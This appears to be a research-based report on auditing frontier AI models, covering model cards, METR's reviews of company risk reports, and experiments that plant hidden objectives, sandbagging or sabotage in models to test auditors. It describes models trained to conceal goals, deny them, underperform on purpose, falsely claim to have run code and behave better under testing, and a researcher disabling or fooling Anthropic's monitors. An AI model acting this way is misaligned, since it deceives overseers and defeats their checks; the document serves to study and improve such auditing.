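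A model card is an original record of what the developer told the public, which gives it legal weight in California under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026. The Act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

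An auditor needs test records or logs to show that a statement in a model card was false, and evidence of what staff knew at the time to rebut a claim that the developer made it in good faith. The auditor should also save a dated copy of each version, because developers revise these documents. METR wrote two versions of its Opus 4.6 review because Anthropic changed its report between 11 February and 3 March 2026.

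### What cards leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measure of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. They disclosed much more about test results, but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high test score is due to memorization.

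The fall from 58 overstates the decline because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, is much narrower. It applies to reports of chemical and biological benchmark tests, and its 28 criteria cover details such as the exact model version, the number of questions, the scoring method and the performance of human experts. If publishing a detail would help someone misuse a model, the developer can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead.

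Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts assessed the reporting separately, and all three authors then settled disagreements. The companies could then object. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

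Individual tests were documented less fully than these totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23. All three reports predate STREAM. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report of the time was probably worse.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added the missing scores of human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

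*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) had language models score the documentation of 50 AI models against a list of 23 subsections, for under $3 in total. Most providers scored below 60 per cent, with the largest gaps in their documentation of deception, hallucinations and child safety. xAI was among the leaders at about 80 per cent, although it came joint last in Wan and colleagues' index. Nearly half the weight in the *Atlas* goes to safety evaluations and critical risks, whereas about a third of the index's indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. An auditor can therefore learn little from an overall transparency score without knowing which disclosures raise it.

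A report can get a perfect score for completeness even if the tests it describes were poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes its own completeness measure, warns that developers may present a high score as proof of a good evaluation when it shows only good documentation. McCaslin and colleagues likewise limit STREAM to assessing the quality of reporting.

### An accurate score that misled

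The o3 report also contains a result that differed from what outsiders measured. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. Both models scored 59 per cent, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list, while SecureBio required them to identify every correct answer, which is much harder. The easier format may have capped the scores and so hidden a nine-point difference.

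None of this makes OpenAI's figures false. OpenAI stated in the report which format it used, SecureBio published its recommendation afterwards, and OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The scores were sound evidence of how the models did on the easier format, but they did little to show that o3 had not improved. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained that it had made the questions open-ended for a different test, ProtocolQA. A similar note here would have warned readers against comparing the two models.

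### Outside reviews of company reports

A developer can ask an outside organization to review its report before or after publication. The reviewer usually sees more than the public but still depends on what the company supplies. METR has published several such reviews. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to models and credits to run them.

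In October 2025 METR published a narrow review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had tested whether an attacker could make the model dangerous by training it further. METR reviewed the method and saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned testing for catastrophic risks and its staff could carry them out within 14 business days.

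METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own categories add up to eight. OpenAI may have included the one urgent item that METR classed as partly addressed, which asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model has "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so METR had to rely on OpenAI's word that they existed. METR concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent items. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

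OpenAI also had to approve METR's text. It asked METR to remove a passage about differences between the draft paper and the published one, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost evidence of what happened during drafting.

The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal review of it and samples of test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on, such as that the model had not deliberately underperformed in tests.

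One question was how much training had rewarded the model for written reasoning that looks harmless. Such pressure makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Other answers remained hard to check. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistency, but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into successive models. METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning.

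METR's 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report drew on the five redacted passages, answers to more than two dozen questions and METR's own measurements of the model. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. METR also dropped or downgraded several objections because of private explanations from Anthropic, so readers have to trust both organisations on those points.

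### The survey of 16 employees

Two of Anthropic's 2026 reports relied on an internal survey about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed it could do so within three months, given better tools. Anthropic also reported in the system card that three participants had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and all of them then changed their answers, according to METR's March review.

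That was wrong. While preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had "clearly" been answering something different. An accurate summary would have been fifteen negative answers after follow-up and one missing answer. METR had repeated the error in March because it relied on Anthropic's account of the survey, and even in May it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

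The original answers were weak evidence anyway. The most negative option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all fifteen people could have put the chance at 40 per cent. The survey's title and wording suggested it was meant to rule out a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it would have missed any answers that wrongly implied lower risk.

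METR judged the report's evidence inadequate for its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR still accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. A company's power to veto makes published reviews a selected sample, because readers never see the ones it blocks. The problem is smaller here because Anthropic let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared, and because the May review was published with its criticism intact.

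### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 combined company information with much more testing of its own. According to *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It also collected incidents of misbehaviour from public documents, private company reports and its own tests.

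The largest change from the earlier reviews was in how METR examined monitoring. In 2025, METR relied on Anthropic's evidence that the company's monitors were accurate. For the 2026 report, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, played the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find the monitors very hard to beat.

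That judgement rests partly on trust, because METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and on what they told it about their models' architecture and their monitoring. Anthropic's mistaken claim of "negligible" in 2025 was about much the same subject. METR also gathered some independent evidence by measuring how well models performed without written reasoning and testing how misleading that reasoning can be.

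METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR lists a second exercise of this kind for August to October 2026.

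*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that the companies had no power to approve the report. The paper recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings. It concedes that detailed reports take more work and may expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets, which could make companies less willing to take part.

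### Checks that make a card more useful

An auditor with access to the model can re-run a random sample of a card's tests. Suppose a card has 60 results and six are seriously wrong. An auditor who re-runs ten chosen at random has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one wrong result, and re-running twenty raises the chance to 92 per cent. The company should not know the selection in advance. Small differences from the card's scores need not indicate a problem, because on a 200-question test with a score near 50 per cent, two correctly reported runs can differ by as much as 10 percentage points by chance.

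An auditor who re-runs a test exactly as the developer ran it will not discover a poor choice of settings. If an auditor had repeated OpenAI's virology test in the same format, o3 and o1 would probably have scored about 59 per cent again. The auditor therefore needs to vary the settings on some tests, starting with those that matter most to the card's conclusions.

An auditor can also reconcile the card's totals with the run records. For the laboratory questions, the auditor would look for 1,000 runs and account for each one as right, wrong or crashed. Anthropic's survey would have failed this check, because only 15 of the 16 participants gave a final answer to the question.

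*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a file format that would make reconciliation easier. A developer would publish its run records together with the rules that turned them into each reported number, including each rule's version and settings and a list of the data it dropped. Software can record which fields a rule never read, but it cannot recognise every loss of meaning, so the author has to declare some of them, such as a rule discarding the timing of events. A validator checks that the files match their digital fingerprints and that the entries are in order. The auditor still needs an outside count, such as the records of the computers that ran the tests, to catch runs the developer left out of the file.

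Auditors can also compare the public card with internal versions. SB 53 helps by requiring developers who redact the documents it covers to keep the unredacted information for five years. In its two sabotage reviews, METR compared the redacted and unredacted reports and found the redactions broadly reasonable. After the 2025 comparison, METR persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the redacted material.

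Even an unredacted report is a summary. Neither version of the Opus 4.6 report included the problems with the SHADE-Arena experiments, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included the other information it had shared privately. To find such omissions, an auditor has to compare the card with the test records and the staff's own notes on what went wrong.

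## Saved outputs compared with access to weights

An auditor who wants to go beyond a model card can use three sources of evidence about what the model does. The weakest is a file of answers that somebody else collected and saved. Answers that the auditor gets by querying the model are better. Tests on the weights can reveal the most, because they let the auditor train the model further and observe its internal activity. This ranking applies to claims about how a model tends to behave. For a claim that a particular exchange took place, the saved record is the original, and no test on the weights can replace it.

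### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who has only a saved file is limited to the questions someone else asked. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that a small change to a prompt can greatly change the answer. One of the models they study, Google's Gemma 3, expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation. A file of single questions and answers would not show this, however long it was, whereas an auditor who can query the model can continue the conversation.

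Querying also lets the auditor sample repeatedly, for example by asking the same question 100 times and counting the failures. Some interfaces also let the auditor write the opening words of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) classes both techniques as black-box because they involve only text input and output. An ordinary chat window usually offers neither, so the access described as "black-box" can differ considerably between audits.

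With the weights, an auditor can read the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The auditor can also alter the activations and see how the answer changes. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, help the auditor search for inputs that cause failures. Further training can reveal abilities that the model has but doesn't normally display.

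The auditor can do all of this without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs such tests through an interface that prevents copying the weights. Some companies already sell fine-tuning as a service, so their customers can train a model without seeing its weights.

### What a saved answer needs

A saved answer is hard to interpret without a record of the conditions that produced it.

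| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including earlier turns | A reader may blame the last question for behaviour that a long conversation produced |
| System prompt | A harmful reply may come from a role that somebody told the model to play |
| Settings, including temperature and filters | Nobody can rerun the request under the same conditions, or tell whether a filter would have blocked the answer |
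| Model version | The answer may come from a different checkpoint |
| Date | The developer may have changed the surrounding system without changing the version name |
| Tools available, calls made and results returned | A reader cannot tell whether the model did what it says it did |
| Number of attempts, including discarded ones | A one-in-a-thousand answer looks the same as a typical one |

Kane and colleagues discuss a case that shows why the last two records matter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. The saved text alone looks like an ordinary report of a successful test, and a reader can learn that nothing ran only from the tool record. Earlier researchers used a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this behaviour, and Kane and colleagues' own test prompts did not trigger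 it. A single saved example proves that the behaviour exists, but a reader who didn't know about the search could badly overestimate how common it is.

The record should also mark which words the tester wrote. In an experiment at Anthropic, testers gave a model the opening "The next time I'm deployed," and the model continued with a plan to sabotage the company. That is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than if the model had written the whole sentence itself in reply to an ordinary request. A file that kept only the finished text would not show the difference.

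If some of these details are missing, the answer can still be a useful lead, because the auditor can try the prompt on the live model. Even a complete record goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when one fails.

### The case for access to weights

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. Their paper supports this position with a survey of existing methods and does not experimentally compare auditors with different access. They object that a system has too many possible inputs to test and that querying does not let an auditor study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them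 without fixing the underlying fault. And a model's explanation of a decision may not match how the model reached it.

They then give reasons to expect more from white-box access. Gradients make searching for failures more efficient, and researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimising them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Further training on a few examples can restore harmful abilities that a developer believed it had removed. Inspecting a model's internals might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of even-handed answers.

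Casper and colleagues similarly argue for outside-the-box access, since training data and internal test results can show an auditor where to look. They also want every audit to disclose what access the auditors had, because readers need this to interpret the result.

The paper was soon dismissed by mathbabe, an auditor whose company does black-box work, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), as academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends querying as the minimum but leaves open when an audit needs more. Researchers have since tried to answer that question by planting a known behaviour in a model and seeing who can find it.

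### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these experiments, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained their model on invented documents that described such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. It came to do whatever reward models would score highly according to those documents, including things that the second round of training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

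Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had both the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into "features" that people can often label, such as a feature that is active when the text concerns reward models. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective.

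The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without weights. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. The objective came from documents in that data, so a team could find them with a good search, without looking inside the model.

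Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts than human teams could make. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help make sense of activations. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and the success rate rose to 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability and the data search were both key to finding the objective, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of access to the weights either. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

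### Querying against internal tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of several versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models were trained on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods, 56 in total.

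An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Special prompting techniques, with the agent writing each prompt | Queries | 34.5–35.0% |
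| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a second AI model producing many varied prompts | Queries | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with the same help | Queries | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with the same help | Queries | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only queries. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker resistance training. On models with the stronger resistance training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The best query-only tools outperformed the white-box tools even on the models where the white-box tools did best.

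The tools' usefulness varied a great deal between models. One model became sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs by chatting, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with either of two querying tools. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but having the model write users' messages did, because it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

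The internal tools may seem weak partly because the agent uses them poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent fails to use it. In one case, an agent was auditing a model that cheated on coding tests. The sparse autoencoder identified features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions. A skilled person might have investigated those features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that current internal tools have not clearly improved auditing agents, and treats this as an open problem.

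Cywiński and colleagues got similar results with models that kept one of three secrets: a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Techniques in which the auditor wrote part of the conversation uncovered the instruction and the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Tools that examined the models' internals usually helped too, but less.

These results are evidence against the expectation that inspecting a model's internals will generally reveal more than asking it good questions, at least with current tools. But they don't show that querying is enough for a rigorous audit, even if black-box access is the most productive kind for many purposes. The best tool in *AuditBench* still missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of runs, although the agent had ten guesses and every model had something to find. An auditor of a real model would not know whether there was anything to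 find, and each wrong guess would be a false alarm.

### When a model explains itself

Querying works particularly well when a model describes its own behaviour truthfully. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with given features, using hidden rules. Some models explained their true rule, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model, sometimes with an explanation or the output of one internal tool, and then had to predict further decisions.

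When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other well-known tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let X be a new case, Y the model's decision on it, D the decisions already seen, V the model's explanation and W the output of the internal tool. For the best possible predictor,

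gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y;W | D,V,X)).

If the tool only repeats what the answers and explanation have already revealed, the mutual information under the root is zero and the tool cannot improve accuracy. If the tool adds 0.02 units of information (about 0.03 bits, since the formula uses natural logarithms), it can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The value of white-box access therefore depends on how much the auditor could have learned by questioning the model.

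### Planted behaviours and real ones

All these comparisons use "model organisms", models that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way so that the correct audit finding is known in advance. The training can make a tool look better or worse. Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box tools were unrealistically effective in an early version of their study, because narrow training had left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations. They corrected this by adding unrelated conversations to the training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that one white-box tool's performance varied substantially with the training method, even when the planted behaviour was equally strong.

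Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that many of the *Pando* models had lost some of their general ability to chat and reason. When they retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, one internal tool improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the test models may have contributed to that tool's poor results.

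Wang and colleagues also planted racial, gender and age biases in medical models and had an AI agent look for them. All three internal tools they tried helped the agent find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias. Querying alone did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. An auditor who relied on any one of these experiments could draw the wrong conclusion about which tool to use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours extend to natural ones.

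In an experiment closer to a company's real procedure, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor at Anthropic received five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. An automated tester had questioned the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, each with a score and a summary. The auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

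An auditor with only the overall report and the average scores would have missed two of the three saboteurs, both of which the saved outputs exposed. Summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it no longer stood out once the tester combined thousands of these summaries, because all five models sometimes behaved erratically. The saboteurs were probably easier to detect than they could have been, since nobody had trained them to hide.

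### Further training as a test

Later evidence has supported Casper and colleagues' argument for further training more than their argument for inspection. Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of models. Only one model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, which appeared only in particular circumstances. They tried ten prompting techniques on every model, collected 100 answers for each, and could not tell the models in a pair apart.

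They then trained each model on obvious examples of the behaviour, but let only a small, random fraction of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to display it openly. When 5 per cent of the weights could change, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to display it faster in all five pairs.

Kane and colleagues divide a model's score after limited training by its score after unrestricted training, so that they can compare behaviours that differ in difficulty. For Qwen3.6, the ratio was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, which the model was known to do. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which earlier searches had not found. The test stops working if too much of the model is free to change, because any model can then learn the behaviour.

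The auditor has to suspect roughly what the behaviour is and needs another model or behaviour to compare it with, but does not have to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not tested the method against alternatives in a realistic audit.

Further training also helped in a blind exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and others, but did not make detection reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which concealed their abilities in tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could question the models and examine their internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training drew out the full ability of the models that were concealing it, but sometimes improved honest models too, which made the two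 kinds hard to tell apart. The score doesn't estimate how well auditors would usually do, because it comes from a single team whose opponents were trying to defeat it. The exercise shows that some planted behaviours can resist detection even by people with deep access.

### What weights cannot settle

An auditor who inspects weights still has to choose inputs, because activations exist only while the model is processing an input. In *AuditBench*, most of the tools that read activations ran on 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts engages the hidden behaviour, the activations may show no trace of it. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason their internal tools did less well when they asked the model for the secret directly, since a model can refuse such a request without drawing on the secret.

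Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't show that the concept affects its decisions. Zhong and colleagues found that most tools that examine a model's internals mainly detected what information was in the model's input, and only the gradient methods tracked which parts of it determined the answer. In the political pandering example, a model might register a user's politics but never act on them. Failing to find any trace of the user's politics would be more informative, but only if the auditor's classifier could have detected one.

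Intervening in a model can also create false evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the auditing agent wasted time investigating.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which makes good test results weaker evidence. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. If it does, the auditor has a reason to distrust good test results, but still needs records of real use to learn how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

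### Reading one harmful answer and 1,000 harmless ones

Suppose an auditor receives two files about the same model. The first contains one answer, dated 3 March, in which the model gives instructions for making a toxin. It includes the full prompt and settings, and a note that the tester made 5,000 attempts and kept the one that worked. The second file contains 1,000 harmless answers to requests about chemistry. Assume for now that both files are authentic and come from the right model.

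| Claim | One harmful answer | 1,000 harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer on this occasion | Supported | Supported for each answer |
| The model can give toxin instructions | Supported, under the recorded conditions | Neither supported nor refuted |
| The model rarely gives them | Little support without the other 4,999 attempts | Supported only if somebody drew the answers at random from a known set |
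| The model never gives them | Refuted | Not supported |
| The model has no hidden ability to give them | Refuted | Not supported |
| Following the instructions would produce the toxin | Not supported until an expert checks them | Not relevant |
| The developer filtered toxin recipes out of the training data | Weak evidence against | Almost no evidence either way |

If the 1,000 answers are a random sample of the month's chemistry requests, the failure rate for such requests is below about 0.3 per cent by the rule of three. If the developer chose the answers, they set no useful limit on that rate. The two files don't contradict each other in either case, because a model that failed once in every 5,000 requests would produce 1,000 harmless answers in a row 82 per cent of the time.

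The auditor's interpretation of the harmful answer should depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with that failure rate has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 5,000 attempts, but only a 0.02 per cent chance in a single attempt. If the tester had succeeded on the first try, the auditor would have reason to suspect a much higher rate, at least for that prompt.

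With query access, the auditor can send the harmful prompt another 200 times. Ten harmful answers would suggest a failure rate of about 5 per cent on that prompt, but wouldn't show the rate on others. With the weights, the auditor could also train the model on a few examples and see how readily it then gives such instructions. That result would matter most if customers can fine-tune the model or somebody might steal it, and less for people who use it only through a filtered chat service.

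If all 200 new answers are harmless, the failure rate on that prompt is now probably below 1.5 per cent. The harmful answer the model gave on 3 March may have been a rare failure that the tester happened to catch, or the developer may have changed the model or its filters since then. The auditor cannot tell which without knowing exactly what system produced each set of answers.

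## Whether the model examined is the model deployed

An auditor who tests a model and then reports on a deployed system assumes that the service runs the tested weights in the tested configuration, and that neither changed during the period the report covers. If any of these assumptions is false, the test results can be accurate and still be poor evidence about what users received. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1 May and signs a report covering May to July. If the developer shortens the model's reasoning on 20 May, the tests describe the service for only 19 of the 92 days.

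### What can differ

A name such as "Sonnet 4" identifies a product, and a lot can change behind the name.

| What can differ | How the tested system can depart from the one in use |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Testers receive weights from another point in training, or weights tuned for a particular test |
| Numerical precision | The service stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory |
| System prompt | An app adds instructions that the tester's requests lacked |
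| Filters | The app blocks answers that the bare model would give |
| Reasoning budget | The service lets the model write less reasoning before it answers |
| Routing | Some requests go to another model or another type of server |
| Serving software | A bug changes which words the service picks |
| Later updates | The developer changes any of these after the test |

Quantization reduces the precision of a model's weights by rounding them, which makes the model cheaper to run. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) compared builds of several open models that differed only in precision. The compressed builds still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, but about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions contained unprompted stereotypes. Ferrara does not claim that more compression reliably makes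 a model more biased, because that result depended on which model judged the answers. The firmer finding is that short safety tests leave out long, open-ended answers, so they cannot show that compression left those answers unchanged. In the cases Ferrara examined, a build's precision label also understated its compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

With open models, test results also depend on the company that runs the weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, names faults at these companies as the biggest source of errors in evaluations. Some services cut answers off below the length they advertised. When Epoch sent requests to Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting, so an OpenAI open model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An auditor who wrote "high effort" in the test record would have recorded the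 setting they requested instead of the one that ran.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

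LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. Scores on the leaderboard are often very close, according to The Decoder, so the difference in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality. But the votes were evidence about the experimental version, so anyone who used them to choose the standard version was relying on a test of a different model.

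Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in March 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). LMArena did not require companies to publish them all. If 27 variants are equally good and a company publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

In January 2026 The Decoder reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the published scores did not describe any single model. Meta's head of generative AI had earlier denied that Meta had trained on test questions, and blamed the uneven quality users noticed on outside services that had not yet set the model up properly. Both statements could be true even if LeCun is right, because neither is about which version was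 used for which benchmark.

### The announced and released o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. On 18 April 2025, two days after the model's release, Epoch AI published a score of about 10 per cent. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version and that the number of problems in the test had since changed. The amount of computing probably differed too. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying in December that the result used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing on each question.

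The model, the computing and the questions all differed, so nobody can work out from the two scores how much each contributed. The organisers of a second benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, gave both versions the same set of puzzles, which removes the difference in questions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with more computing. The released o3 scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of computing. The preview's training had also included three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

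The December scores were a poor guide to what customers would get in April. They may have been better evidence of what OpenAI's own staff could do with the model, since staff had the preview and the computing power to run it. The right version to test depends on whose use the claim is about.

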